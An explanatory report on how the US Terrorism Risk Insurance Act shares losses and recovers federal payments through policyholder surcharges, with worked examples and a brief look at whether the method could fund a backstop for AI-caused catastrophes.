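# Recovering Federal Terrorism Insurance Payments Through Later Surcharges, and Whether the Method Could Work for AI Catastrophes

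## How the federal terrorism insurance program shares losses

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), the US federal government pays part of the insurance claims that follow a major terrorist attack. Insurers bear the first portion of the loss. The Treasury pays 80 percent of the rest, up to an annual limit, and can later recover some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policyholders' premiums. A government promise to pay losses above what private insurers or firms can bear is called a backstop. TRIA is a possible model for a backstop against catastrophes that AI systems cause, but who should repay the government in that case, and when, is an open question.

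### Why Congress created the program

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers seldom treated terrorism as a separate risk, and commercial policies generally covered it at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the Federal Insurance Office, the part of the Treasury that helps run the program. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, reimbursed about two-thirds of those losses.

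The reinsurers then largely left the market. They withdrew because they had no public data on terrorism risk and no models of it, so they could not price it, according to *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (Webel, 2022), an overview for the Congressional Research Service. Primary insurers, which sell policies directly to customers, also lacked data and models, and they had now lost their reinsurance. They asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism from commercial policies, as those policies had long excluded war, and most regulators agreed.

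For most of 2002, businesses could buy terrorism cover only at very high prices, if at all. Some transactions in real estate, construction, transport and energy cannot go ahead without insurance, so people feared that the shortage would stall projects and eliminate jobs. Webel describes the evidence of how much damage the shortage did as largely anecdotal, and some observers think it inconclusive. Congress nevertheless responded to these fears by passing TRIA in November 2002.

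The Act set up a program inside the Treasury that was supposed to last three years, to give private insurers time to start pricing the risk again and build the capacity to carry it. Congress has extended it four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. The 2007 extension added attacks by domestic terrorists to the original law's coverage of attacks by foreign ones. Most of the other changes moved costs from the government to insurers. For instance, the federal share of losses above an insurer's deductible was 85 percent until 2015, then fell by one point a year to 80 percent.

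### What insurers must offer, and on which policies

Every insurer that sells the kinds of commercial insurance listed in the Act must take part. It must offer terrorism cover in all of those policies, on terms that do not differ materially from those for other causes of loss. The Act leaves the price to insurers and state regulators.

Customers who decline the standard offer of terrorism coverage can negotiate something narrower or go without. But state law requires workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work, to cover terrorism. About 78 percent of customers bought terrorism coverage in 2019, according to Webel.

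Policyholders pay their insurers for terrorism coverage. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, excluding captive insurers (companies that businesses set up to insure themselves). That is between 1 and 2 percent of all premiums in the relevant lines of insurance. The U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, which is the text of the law with its later amendments, does not charge insurers an advance premium for the federal backstop, and the federal share of any claim comes out of general Treasury funds.

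The program covers commercial property and casualty insurance, which is roughly the insurance businesses buy against damage to their property and liability to others. It excludes insurance on private homes and cars, as well as several kinds of business insurance.

| Included | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Fire and related property cover | Commercial automobile |
| Commercial multiple peril (packages of property and liability cover) | Professional liability |
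| Workers' compensation | Medical malpractice |
| General liability and products liability | Health and life |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Private mortgage, title and financial guaranty |
| Ocean and inland marine | Crop, farm owners and federal flood |
| Aircraft | Surety, burglary and theft |
| Boiler and machinery | Reinsurance |

The excluded lines include two that cover large areas of ordinary business risk: professional liability insurance, which pays when a client sues over faulty advice or services, and commercial automobile insurance, which covers company vehicles. Commercial cyber insurance is not listed as a separate line, but Treasury regulations include it in the program when an insurer writes it within one of the included lines.

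The list of included lines determines which losses qualify. Premiums in those lines, called eligible premium, also set the size of each insurer's deductible and serve as the base for any later surcharge. Eligible premium came to $327 billion in 2025.

### From the attack to the federal payment

Suppose a bomb wrecks an office tower whose owner has accepted terrorism cover. The owner files a claim with its insurer as usual. The insurer pays the claim and then applies to the Treasury, which can contribute only after several conditions are met.

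The Secretary of the Treasury must first certify the attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The act must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure. It must have caused damage in the United States, with a few exceptions such as American aircraft and diplomatic premises abroad. One or more individuals must have committed it in an effort to coerce the American public or to influence the government by coercion. An accident therefore cannot qualify, however much it costs, and neither would an AI failure in which no one intended harm.

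The Secretary may not certify an act that causes $5 million or less in property and casualty insurance losses. An act of declared war is also ineligible, except for workers' compensation claims. Within those limits, the Secretary alone decides whether to certify an act. The Secretary cannot delegate that decision, and no court can review it. Without certification, the Treasury pays nothing and has nothing to recover.

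Even after an act is certified, the Treasury pays nothing unless insured losses from all certified acts in that calendar year exceed $200 million, a threshold called the program trigger. Losses that policyholders bear themselves, such as deductibles, do not count toward it. The original program had no trigger. Congress introduced one of $50 million for 2006, doubled it for 2007, and later raised it in steps to the current $200 million, which has applied since 2020.

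Each insurer must then pay a deductible equal to 20 percent of its eligible premium in the previous calendar year. Companies under common control count as one insurer for this purpose. The Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20 percent, its co-share. The insurer may buy private reinsurance for its share of the losses. The Treasury reduces its payment only if that payment and the reinsurance together would exceed the insurer's total losses.

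Because the deductible grows with the insurer, the federal bill depends heavily on whose customers the attack hits. Three invented insurers show the effect, in billions of dollars:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible premium in the previous year | 10.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Insurer deductible (20 percent) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Insured loss from the attack | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
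| Loss above the deductible | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Treasury pays (80 percent of that) | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Insurer pays | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The attack costs $9.4 billion, of which the Treasury pays $3.2 billion. Insurer C loses more than twice as much as Insurer B but receives nothing, because its loss is small relative to its size. The Treasury would have owed $5.92 billion if the whole loss had fallen on Insurer A, and nothing if it had been spread across every insurer in the country in proportion to premium.

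At 20 percent of the $327 billion in eligible premium for 2025, insurers' deductibles total about $65 billion, more than the September 2001 attacks cost them. Even a loss that large would leave every insurer within its deductible if it were spread in proportion to their premiums. But attacks strike particular buildings in particular cities, so Webel expects federal payments to begin at total losses well below $65 billion.

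The last limit is a cap of $100 billion a year on total insured losses, including both the insurers' and the Treasury's shares. The Treasury may not pay for losses above the cap, and an insurer that has met its deductible does not have to either. The Secretary then determines what share of claims insurers must pay, and policyholders are left with the rest unless Congress decides to help them. Insurers must tell customers about the cap when they offer, sell and renew a policy. The federal bill for a single year must stay below $80 billion because insurers pay their deductibles first and the Treasury pays 80 percent of the remainder.

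### Paying afterwards

Insurers normally collect premiums before losses occur and pay claims from that money, which is called ex ante funding. The government's part of TRIA uses ex post funding, which means raising the money for a loss after it happens. The federal government keeps no fund for terrorism losses. The Treasury pays insurers first and then collects the surcharge from commercial policyholders, a process called recoupment.

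How much the government must recover depends on the size of the loss. After a medium-sized attack, as Webel explains, the government in effect lends the industry money and then spreads the cost over several years and over policyholders generally. After a very large attack, it bears more of the cost itself and need not recover all of it. The dividing line depends on the aggregate retention amount, an industry-wide loss figure that the Treasury calculates each year ($58.7 billion for 2026). The Act also sets deadlines for the part that the Treasury must recover.

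This kind of arrangement suited the conditions of 2002. Congress stated in the Act that financial institutions lacked the information to make valid estimates of how likely future attacks were or what they would cost, and a premium charged in advance would have required those estimates. A surcharge imposed afterwards can be based on the actual cost. However, the government then has to find people who can still pay, and be willing to charge them, when the economy may be recovering from an attack.

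No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an act of terrorism under TRIA, so the Treasury has never paid an insurer under the program and no policyholder has ever paid the surcharge. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, confirmed that this was still true in late September 2026. The closest well-known case is the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. President Obama called it an act of terror, but losses in the eligible lines of insurance did not reach the $5 million that certification requires. More than two decades of calm in the terrorism insurance market are therefore some evidence that the federal promise is valuable to insurers, but very little evidence about whether the Treasury could get its money back.

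The program expires on 31 December 2027 unless Congress renews it. The House of Representatives passed a seven-year extension, H.R. 7128, by an overwhelming majority at the end of June 2026, and the Senate passed its own, S. 4395, by unanimous consent on 28 September. The two bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). As of 5 December neither had become law, but House leaders had scheduled the Senate bill for 8 December under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Newsroom America, 2026, *House to Vote on Postal Facility Namings, Stock Trading Ban*). If the House passes it unchanged, the bill goes to the President and, if enacted, will extend the program until 2034.

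## How the amount to be recovered is calculated

After a certified attack, the Treasury must recover some of what it paid insurers and may recover the rest. The Act calls the compulsory part the mandatory recoupment amount. Mandatory recoupment is meant to make the private insurance market as a whole bear each year's terrorism losses up to a set level, the aggregate retention amount.

Insurers with claims from the attack pay their deductibles and co-shares immediately. If those payments total less than the aggregate retention amount, commercial policyholders across the country must pay a surcharge that covers the difference or the Treasury's payout, whichever is smaller, plus a 40 percent markup. If insurers' payments reach the aggregate retention amount, the Treasury may still impose a surcharge but does not have to.

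### The formula

The calculation covers all certified attacks in one calendar year. It needs three figures:

- L is the total of insured losses.
- D is the combined deductibles of the insurers that suffered losses.
- A is the aggregate retention amount for that year.

Suppose every affected insurer's losses exceed its deductible. Together the insurers pay their deductibles and 20 percent of the remaining losses. Call this amount U, for losses that the government leaves uncompensated:

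U = D + 0.2 × (L − D)

The Treasury pays the rest, F:

F = L − U = 0.8 × (L − D)

Section 103(e) of the Act, in the text that the U.S. Treasury publishes, then compares A with L, takes the smaller of the two and subtracts U. The result is the mandatory recoupment amount, M:

M = (the smaller of A and L) − U, or zero if that is negative

Finally, the Treasury must collect 140 percent of M from policyholders, or 1.4 × M.

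When total losses (L) are below the aggregate retention amount (A), the smaller figure is L, so M equals L − U, which is the whole federal payment. When losses are above A, M equals A − U, and the Treasury does not have to recover everything. As long as M is above zero, the part it may leave uncollected is L − A, the amount by which losses exceed A.

If an insurer's losses are smaller than its deductible, as Insurer C's were in the earlier example, D should include only those losses, not its full deductible. The total loss in that example is far below A, so the Treasury would have to recover its entire $3.2 billion payment and would collect $4.48 billion to do so.

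### How the Treasury sets the aggregate retention amount

Since 2020, the aggregate retention amount has equalled the average, over the previous three years, of the combined deductibles of all insurers in the program. Each insurer's deductible is 20 percent of its eligible premium in the year before, so the figure is 20 percent of average eligible premium over three years. The Treasury Department's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025) gives the inputs for 2026, shown here in billions of dollars:

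| Deductible year | Premium year | Eligible premium | Combined deductibles (20 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2022 | 269.5 | 53.9 |
| 2024 | 2023 | 291.4 | 58.3 |
| 2025 | 2024 | 319.2 | 63.8 |
| Average | | 293.4 | 58.67 |

The exact figure is $58,673,180,666.

Businesses pay these premiums for their whole policies, of which terrorism cover is only a tiny part. The aggregate retention amount therefore follows the general price and volume of business insurance, and it can rise quickly even when the threat of terrorism has not changed.

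The aggregate retention amount is also based on older premiums than insurers' deductibles are. The amount for 2026 uses premiums from 2022 to 2024, while an insurer with losses from an attack in 2026 would pay a deductible based on its 2025 premium. Combined deductibles for 2026 come to about $65 billion, some $7 billion more than the aggregate retention amount.

The Treasury had not published its notice for 2027 by 5 December 2026, but its last two annual notices came out in the second half of December. Replacing the 2022 premium with the $327 billion for 2025 gives an estimate of about $62.5 billion for 2027.

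Congress originally wrote the amount into the Act and raised it in steps. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), the 2005 extension reduced the government's exposure partly by increasing mandatory recoupment. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the 2015 extension raised the amount from $27.5 billion to $37.5 billion over five years and then tied it to deductibles, and that the 2019 extension left that rule essentially unchanged. The Treasury Department's notice *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2024 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* and its counterpart for 2025 show how fast the amount has grown recently.

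| Year of attack | Aggregate retention amount ($ billion) | Share of M that the Treasury must collect |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 10.0 | 100 percent |
| 2004 | 12.5 | 100 percent |
| 2005 | 15.0 | 100 percent |
| 2006 | 25.0 | 100 percent |
| 2007 | 27.5 | 100 percent |
| 2008–2014 | 27.5 | 133 percent |
| 2015–2019 | 29.5, rising by 2.0 a year to 37.5 | 140 percent |
| 2020 | 40.9 | 140 percent |
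| 2024 | 48.5 | 140 percent |
| 2025 | 53.4 | 140 percent |
| 2026 | 58.7 | 140 percent |

The figure has grown by 43 percent since 2020 without any vote in Congress. The increase has been hard to predict, partly because the government had little consistent data on the terrorism insurance market before 2015. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of bills for Congress. Its *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*, an analysis from shortly before the 2015 extension passed, projected that the new rule would produce a figure of about $50 billion in 2020. The figure did not pass $50 billion until 2025.

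### Three attacks worked through

The following examples apply the 2026 figure to three imaginary attacks. In each one, every affected insurer's losses exceed its deductible. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Attack costing 20 | Attack costing 90 | Attack costing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductibles of affected insurers (D) | 8 | 30 | 50 |
| Insurers pay (U) | 10.4 | 42 | 60 |
| Treasury pays (F) | 9.6 | 48 | 40 |
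| Smaller of A and L | 20 | 58.67 | 58.67 |
| Mandatory recoupment (M) | 9.6 | 16.67 | 0 |
| Treasury must collect (1.4 × M) | 13.44 | 23.34 | 0 |
| Federal payment left to the Treasury's discretion | 0 | 31.33 | 40 |

In the $20 billion attack, insurers pay their $8 billion of deductibles and $2.4 billion of the remaining $12 billion. The Treasury pays the other $9.6 billion. Because losses are well below the aggregate retention amount, policyholders must repay the Treasury's full $9.6 billion, plus the extra 40 percent.

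In the $90 billion attack, insurers pay $42 billion, which is $16.67 billion less than the aggregate retention amount. Policyholders must make up that shortfall. The Treasury pays $48 billion and can decide whether to recover the other $31.33 billion.

The $100 billion attack is the largest the program covers. Insurers pay $60 billion, slightly more than the aggregate retention amount, so the Treasury does not have to recover any of the $40 billion it pays.

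### Why larger losses can mean less compulsory repayment

Suppose an attack affects insurers with combined deductibles of $30 billion. As losses rise from $30 billion to $58.67 billion, each extra dollar costs the Treasury 80 cents, which policyholders must repay. Mandatory recoupment peaks at $22.9 billion when losses reach $58.67 billion.

Beyond that point, insurers still pay 20 cents of each extra dollar of loss. This narrows the gap between their payments and the aggregate retention amount, which no longer rises with losses. Policyholders cover that gap through mandatory recoupment, so recoupment falls by 20 cents for every extra dollar of loss, to $14.7 billion at the $100 billion cap. Over the same range, the Treasury's payment rises from $22.9 billion to $56 billion.

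The government would be surest of getting its money back after the attacks that cost it least. This can look perverse, but it follows from treating the aggregate retention amount as a cap on what the private market must pay. In this example, insurers and policyholders together pay $58.67 billion toward any attack with losses above that amount, not counting the extra 40 percent. As losses grow, the affected insurers pay more of that sum and policyholders elsewhere pay less. Taxpayers pay everything above it unless the Treasury decides otherwise.

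The same arithmetic could reduce the amount to be recovered if estimated losses rise as claims come in. The Act requires the Treasury to publish an estimate of insured losses within 90 days of an attack and to update it at least once a year. If the first estimate is $60 billion and deductibles are $30 billion, mandatory recoupment is $22.67 billion. If the estimate later rises to $90 billion, the Treasury's own payment doubles from $24 billion to $48 billion, but mandatory recoupment falls to $16.67 billion. The total that policyholders must pay, including the extra 40 percent, falls by $8.4 billion. The Treasury would have to recalculate the amount and compare it with what insurers had already sent in.

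### How the spread of losses changes the amount

Two attacks with the same total cost can lead to very different surcharges, depending on how many insurers they affect. Here is a $90 billion attack under four assumptions about the affected insurers' deductibles, again in billions of dollars:

| Deductibles of affected insurers | Treasury pays | Mandatory recoupment | Treasury must collect | Left to discretion |
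|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 32.67 | 45.74 | 31.33 |
| 30 | 48 | 16.67 | 23.34 | 31.33 |
| 50 | 32 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 31.33 |
| 60 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

An extra dollar of deductibles shifts 80 cents of the loss from the Treasury to insurers, so mandatory recoupment also falls by 80 cents. Once losses are above the aggregate retention amount, this reduction is four times as large as the one from an extra dollar of loss. So nobody can say in advance exactly how large an attack must be before the Treasury may forgo repayment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* describes the dollar thresholds between small, medium and large losses as uncertain because they depend on how losses are distributed among insurers.

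Under the 2026 figures, an attack whose losses fell on every insurer in proportion to its premium would never lead to mandatory recoupment, because insurers would have paid more than the aggregate retention amount before the Treasury owed anything.

Real attacks are usually more concentrated than that. For mandatory recoupment to be zero at the $100 billion cap, the affected insurers' deductibles must total at least $48.3 billion. That would require insurers with about three-quarters of all eligible premium to each lose more than their deductibles. An attack on one city could cause $100 billion of losses without affecting that much of the market, so the zero in the third worked example is possible but should not be taken as typical.

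The chance of a widely spread loss would matter more if Congress applied the same formula to AI catastrophes. A bomb damages buildings in one place, but a fault in a widely used AI system could lead to claims in many industries and regions at once. Insurers would then bear more of the loss through their deductibles, the government would pay less, and policyholders might not have to repay any of the government's share.

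### Why the Treasury must collect 140 percent

The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2020), the audit agency of Congress, found no substantive discussion of the extra 40 percent's purpose in the legislative record. *Terrorism Risk Insurance: Program Changes Have Reduced Federal Fiscal Exposure* cites the Congressional Budget Office as saying that the extra amount likely makes up for lost tax revenue and gives the government some compensation for bearing risk.

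The government loses some tax revenue because businesses can deduct the surcharge as an expense. A company that pays a surcharge has less taxable profit, or less money for wages, so the government collects less income and payroll tax. When CBO estimates how much a tax of this kind will raise, it subtracts a standard percentage for these losses. In *S. 2244 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2014* (2014), CBO's cost estimate for the Senate bill to extend the program, that percentage ranges from 25.2 percent for 2015 to 26.2 percent for 2024.

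The version of the bill that CBO examined set the collection rate at 135.5 percent. If the government collects $135.50 and loses 26.2 percent of it in other tax revenue, it keeps almost exactly $100. The earlier rate of 133 percent fits the same pattern, because a loss of one-quarter would leave $99.75. The match is too close to be a coincidence, so the bill's sponsors evidently chose a rate at which CBO's method would show policyholders repaying the government in full.

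CBO's method mattered because Congress has budget rules meant to discourage bills that add to projected deficits, and CBO's estimate, known as a score, determines whether a bill does so. CBO estimated that federal payments under the Senate bill would eventually total $4.0 billion. Surcharges would bring in $5.4 billion before the tax adjustment and $4.0 billion after it, so the bill would not add to the deficit over its full life.

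The House raised the rate to 140 percent in the bill it passed in December 2014, and Congress kept that rate in the law it enacted the next month. At 140 percent, each $100 of mandatory recoupment brings in $103 to $105 after the same tax adjustment. CBO estimated that the House bill would reduce deficits by about $120 million over the life of the program. At 100 percent, the bill would have cost about $900 million.

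CBO noted that the 2014 Senate bill did not explicitly require the Treasury to recover interest on its payments, and CBO expected the Treasury not to collect any. If repayment took several years, a margin of 3 to 5 percent would probably not cover the government's borrowing costs. The margin may be somewhat larger today because Congress cut the corporate tax rate in 2017, which made each deduction worth less to businesses and less costly to the government.

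For the $20 billion attack, policyholders pay $13.44 billion in surcharges at this rate. With the 26.2 percent adjustment, the government loses about $3.5 billion in other taxes and keeps $9.9 billion, slightly more than the $9.6 billion it paid out.

### What official models show

GAO and CBO have both modelled recoupment. GAO took individual attacks of a given size and worked out who would pay, while CBO averaged over all the attacks that might happen to estimate the program's cost to the budget.

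In 2014, GAO modelled a hypothetical 2012 attack with $50 billion in insured losses, roughly the scale of the September 2001 attacks in 2013 dollars. It assumed that the losses fell on the ten largest commercial insurers, all with equal market shares. The aggregate retention amount at the time was $27.5 billion. Naamane (2025) recounts in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, a statement to Congress on behalf of GAO, that the government would have borne about $23 billion after mandatory recoupment.

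GAO then tested three ways of reducing that cost:

- Raising the aggregate retention amount to $35 billion cut it to $15 billion.
- Raising deductibles had a similar effect only once they exceeded 35 percent of premium, compared with the actual 20 percent.
- Raising the co-share had no observable effect.

These results follow from the formula. While any mandatory recoupment remains, the government's final cost before the 40 percent markup is L − A, which doesn't depend on the deductible or the co-share. If insurers pay more at the start, policyholders repay less later. In a similar backstop, the aggregate retention amount would therefore likely determine how much taxpayers lose in a large disaster, while the deductible and co-share would mainly determine how the private market divides its portion between the affected insurers and everyone else.

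The higher figure for 2026 would change GAO's result, because a $50 billion attack now falls below the aggregate retention amount and the Treasury would have to recover its whole payment. The same is probably true of a repeat of the September 2001 attacks. CBO estimated in 2014 that only about $35 billion of the $44 billion in insured losses from those attacks would have qualified for the program. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* puts the total at about $60 billion in 2025 dollars. The same proportion of that total is about $48 billion.

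In its 2020 report, GAO compared the 2015 and 2020 rules, assuming that the affected insurers held 25 percent of all eligible premium. For attacks of every size it examined, the government would pay less under the 2020 rules and would recover more of its payment through mandatory recoupment.

Under the same assumption, the affected insurers' deductibles in 2026 would total about $16.4 billion. A $100 billion attack would cost the Treasury $66.9 billion. Mandatory recoupment would be $25.6 billion, and the Treasury would have to collect $35.8 billion. In the third worked example, an attack of the same size required no repayment because its losses affected about three times as much of the market.

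GAO also used a scenario in which insurers had estimated their own losses from an imaginary attack on San Francisco. Total losses would be $39.7 billion. Policyholders would bear $22.8 billion of that through deductibles and other amounts they retain under their policies, although Treasury officials doubted that estimate and thought it might be too high. The recovery formula uses insured losses, which in this scenario would be only about $17 billion, less than half of the total. The Treasury would pay $4.4 billion and would have to recover all of it, which at 140 percent means collecting about $6.2 billion.

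CBO's estimates depend on how likely attacks are. There is very little historical data, so CBO drew on insurers' pricing models, which rely heavily on expert opinion about terrorists' intentions and abilities. In 2014 it estimated that losses covered by the program would average $2.1 billion a year, though it expected losses in most years to be far lower and often zero. It considered a range of possibilities for which insurers an attack would affect, and assumed that the Treasury would meet the legal deadlines for mandatory recoupment and would not use its discretion to recover more.

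That last assumption made the program look costly when the aggregate retention amount was low. In 2007, CBO expected a seven-year extension to add $7.7 billion in federal spending and have a net cost of about $1 billion, because the government would not have to recover all its losses from a rare but very large attack. By early 2015, CBO thought that with an aggregate retention amount of about $50 billion, the government would in principle recover all of its payments in almost all cases.

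Beider and Torregrosa (2020) reached a similar conclusion in a more recent CBO paper, *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget*. They estimated that the program saves the government money on average, mainly because surcharges would more than repay federal spending unless an attack were exceptionally large. The government could still lose money if a later policy change stopped the Treasury from using the surcharge as the law provides. The estimate is therefore good evidence of what the formula would produce if officials followed it, but not of whether they would follow it.

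If premiums keep growing, the discretionary part of recoupment will eventually disappear, because the aggregate retention amount rises with premiums while the $100 billion cap on annual losses is fixed. GAO pointed out that all federal payments could at some point become subject to mandatory recoupment. If the aggregate retention amount grew 5 percent a year from an estimated $62.5 billion in 2027, it would pass $100 billion in 2037. From then on, unless Congress changed the rules, policyholders would have to repay everything the Treasury paid to insurers, however large the attack.

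## How the surcharge would be set and collected

The Act determines how much the Treasury must recover. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024), the regulations at 31 CFR part 50, covers most of the practical steps, with recoupment in subpart J. The Treasury converts the amount it must recover into a percentage of premium. Insurers add that percentage to their customers' bills and send the money to the Treasury every month.

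### From loss estimate to payment

The Treasury first estimates insured losses. Under the Act, in the version the U.S. Treasury publishes, the estimate is due within 90 days of the attack. Under the regulations, the 90 days run from certification, which could come much later. Representative Mike Flood, who sponsored the House bill to extend the program, told the House that the Treasury's review currently has no active deadlines, according to the Congressional Record (2026).

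The estimate gives an early indication of whether the Treasury must recover anything. Once the Treasury has paid insurers and has credible loss figures, it calculates an initial amount to recover. It can require insurers to report their losses and deductibles. If waiting for actual payments would make it miss a legal deadline, it can use a projection. It must then recalculate the amount at least once a year until it is final.

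The Treasury sets the rate by comparing the amount to be collected with the industry's total direct written premium for the latest year. Written premium is the full price of the policies that insurers sell in a period. Earned premium, which determines deductibles, includes only the part that pays for cover already provided. A one-year policy that starts on 1 July and costs $100,000 adds $100,000 to that year's written premium but only about $50,000 to its earned premium.

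The Treasury prefers a surcharge to last at least one full year and any extension to last a full year. It must consider the risk of collecting too much, because later loss figures can reduce the amount due. Subpart J has no procedure for returning the excess to policyholders.

The Treasury then announces the surcharge, normally in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Collection starts on the following 1 January unless that date would give insurers too little notice or make the Treasury miss a deadline. Each year the Treasury must tell insurers whether the surcharge will continue.

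Insurers add the surcharge to every eligible policy that starts or renews during the collection period. The rate in effect on a policy's first day applies to all premium for that policy, including amounts the insurer adds later. A business that renews for a year on 31 December, the day before a surcharge begins, therefore pays no surcharge until its next renewal.

Under the regulations, the policyholder owes the surcharge, although the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) describes it as falling on insurers. If a policyholder refuses to pay, the insurer has the same remedies as it would for an unpaid premium. Nobody may charge a fee or commission on the surcharge. If collecting the surcharge would cost an insurer more than it expects to collect, it may pay the Treasury from its own funds instead of charging policyholders.

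Each month, insurers multiply their written premium by the surcharge rate and send the result to the Treasury. The surcharge on March premiums, for example, is due on the last business day of April. Insurers also file an annual statement on 1 March of the next year. Because the surcharge is calculated on premiums written, not cash received, an insurer may have to pay the Treasury before the customer has paid the insurer. If an insurer refunds part of a premium, it generally also refunds the surcharge on that part and takes a credit from the Treasury.

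The Treasury can audit insurers' records, and after a hearing the Secretary can fine an insurer that fails to charge, collect or remit the surcharge. The maximum fine is the amount in dispute or a fixed sum, whichever is larger. That sum was $1,697,012 in 2024 and rises with inflation. The insurer must pay the fine as well as the missing surcharge, so one that withheld $10 million could owe $20 million.

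### Who pays

Businesses pay the surcharge on all their insurance in the program's lines, whether or not they bought terrorism cover. Neither the Act nor the regulations exempt firms that declined it. After an attack, a firm without terrorism cover would get nothing from the program for its damaged building but would pay the same surcharge rate as a neighbour whose insurer had paid for repairs. Customers of insurers that received no federal money would also pay, as would businesses that opened after the attack.

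The rate applies to the whole premium for eligible insurance, not just the small part that pays for terrorism cover. If a policy combines eligible and excluded insurance, the insurer applies the surcharge only to the premium for the eligible part. If that part isn't priced separately, the insurer uses a reasonable estimate.

A trucking company pays no surcharge on its vehicle insurance, which is an excluded line, but it does pay one on the property insurance for its premises. A large company can reduce its surcharge by bearing more risk itself, because the surcharge applies only to the premiums it pays.

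### What the rates would be

The $319.2 billion of eligible premium for 2024 is earned rather than written premium, but the two are close enough for rough estimates. To collect the $13.44 billion due after the $20 billion attack described earlier, the surcharge would have to raise $6.72 billion a year for two years, or about 2.1 percent of premium. A business with a $100,000 premium would pay about $2,105 a year. With the newer premium figure of $327 billion, it would pay about $2,055.

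Terrorism cover accounts for only 1 to 2 percent of premium, so for two years the average business would pay more in surcharges to reimburse the government for a past attack than it pays for terrorism cover.

The table shows the annual rate for different amounts and collection periods. The last two rows are both for a $90 billion attack. Insurers' combined deductibles are $30 billion in the first of these rows and $10 billion in the second.

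| Amount the Treasury must collect | Over one year | Over two years | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.48 billion | 1.4 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.5 percent |
| $13.44 billion | 4.2 percent | 2.1 percent | 1.4 percent |
| $23.34 billion | 7.3 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.4 percent |
| $45.74 billion | 14.3 percent | 7.2 percent | 4.8 percent |

The Act sets no maximum rate for mandatory recoupment. The rate is whatever will raise the required amount by the deadline, so a short deadline can increase a business's surcharge as much as a larger attack can.

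### When the Treasury has a choice

The Act lists four factors for the Secretary to consider in deciding whether to recover the discretionary part of the federal payment:

- the final cost to taxpayers if the Treasury recovers nothing more
- economic conditions in the commercial market, including insurers' capital, profits and investment returns, and the current stage of the insurance cycle, in which prices rise and fall
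- whether small and medium-sized businesses can afford commercial insurance
- anything else the Secretary considers appropriate.

The first factor favours collecting the money, while the next two would usually favour restraint after a damaging attack. The Act does not rank them, and courts cannot review the Secretary's decision. A Secretary who did not want to collect the money could easily justify that choice.

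A discretionary surcharge cannot exceed 3 percent of a policy's premium in any year. At that maximum, it would raise about $9.6 billion a year. The Treasury would need more than three years to recover the $31.33 billion left to its discretion in the $90 billion example, and more than four to recover the $40 billion in the $100 billion example. The Act sets no deadline for recovering this money.

The Act does not add 40 percent to discretionary recoupment, so nothing would offset the lost tax revenue. After CBO's 26.2 percent adjustment for that loss, $9.6 billion in surcharges would raise about $7.1 billion net for the government.

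The 3 percent limit applies only to the discretionary surcharge, which the Treasury could collect at the same time as the mandatory one. If it collected both for two years after the $90 billion attack, the combined rate would be about 6.7 percent.

### Adjustments for places and types of insurance

A single national percentage would be simplest, but the Act requires the Secretary to consider three factors in deciding whether to vary the surcharge. The first is the economic effect on city business districts, especially on small firms' rents and premiums. The second is the lower risk that rural areas and smaller commercial centres may face, and whether their businesses would be subsidising those in riskier places. The third is how exposed each line of insurance is to terrorism.

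The first two can conflict. A lower rate in cities would protect the places most likely to have suffered the attack, but it would shift costs to rural businesses that face less danger. The Act has no formula for balancing the two.

If the Treasury reduces the mandatory surcharge for one group, it must recover the difference through additional surcharges, under the same deadlines. Suppose rural businesses paid 20 percent of all eligible premium and the Treasury halved their rate after the $20 billion attack. They would pay about 1.05 percent a year over two years. Recovering the difference from everyone else during the same period would raise the others' rate from 2.1 percent to about 2.4 percent.

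### The deadlines

For any attack since the start of 2024, the Treasury must collect all mandatory surcharges by 30 September 2029. It would have had more than five and a half years to do so after an attack in January 2024, but would have about 21 months after one in December 2027, the last month of the current program.

Much of that time could pass before the Treasury collected any money. Suppose an attack in November 2027 causes $20 billion in losses, and the Secretary certifies it in February 2028. The Treasury's loss estimate is due by May. If the Treasury announces the surcharge that summer and follows the normal timetable, collection starts on 1 January 2029. The last month of premiums for which insurers must report and pay the surcharge before the deadline is August 2029, so the Treasury would have to collect $13.44 billion from eight months of premiums. If premiums were spread evenly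 over the year, the rate would have to be about 6.3 percent. Starting collection in July 2028 would reduce it to 3.6 percent.

The regulations soften this deadline by linking the amount due to what the Treasury has paid insurers by then. If it had paid half of its share by September 2029, it would apparently need to have collected only half of the surcharge. This could matter a great deal, because property claims can take years to settle and injury claims can take longer. But the regulations do not set a new deadline for recovering payments the Treasury makes later.

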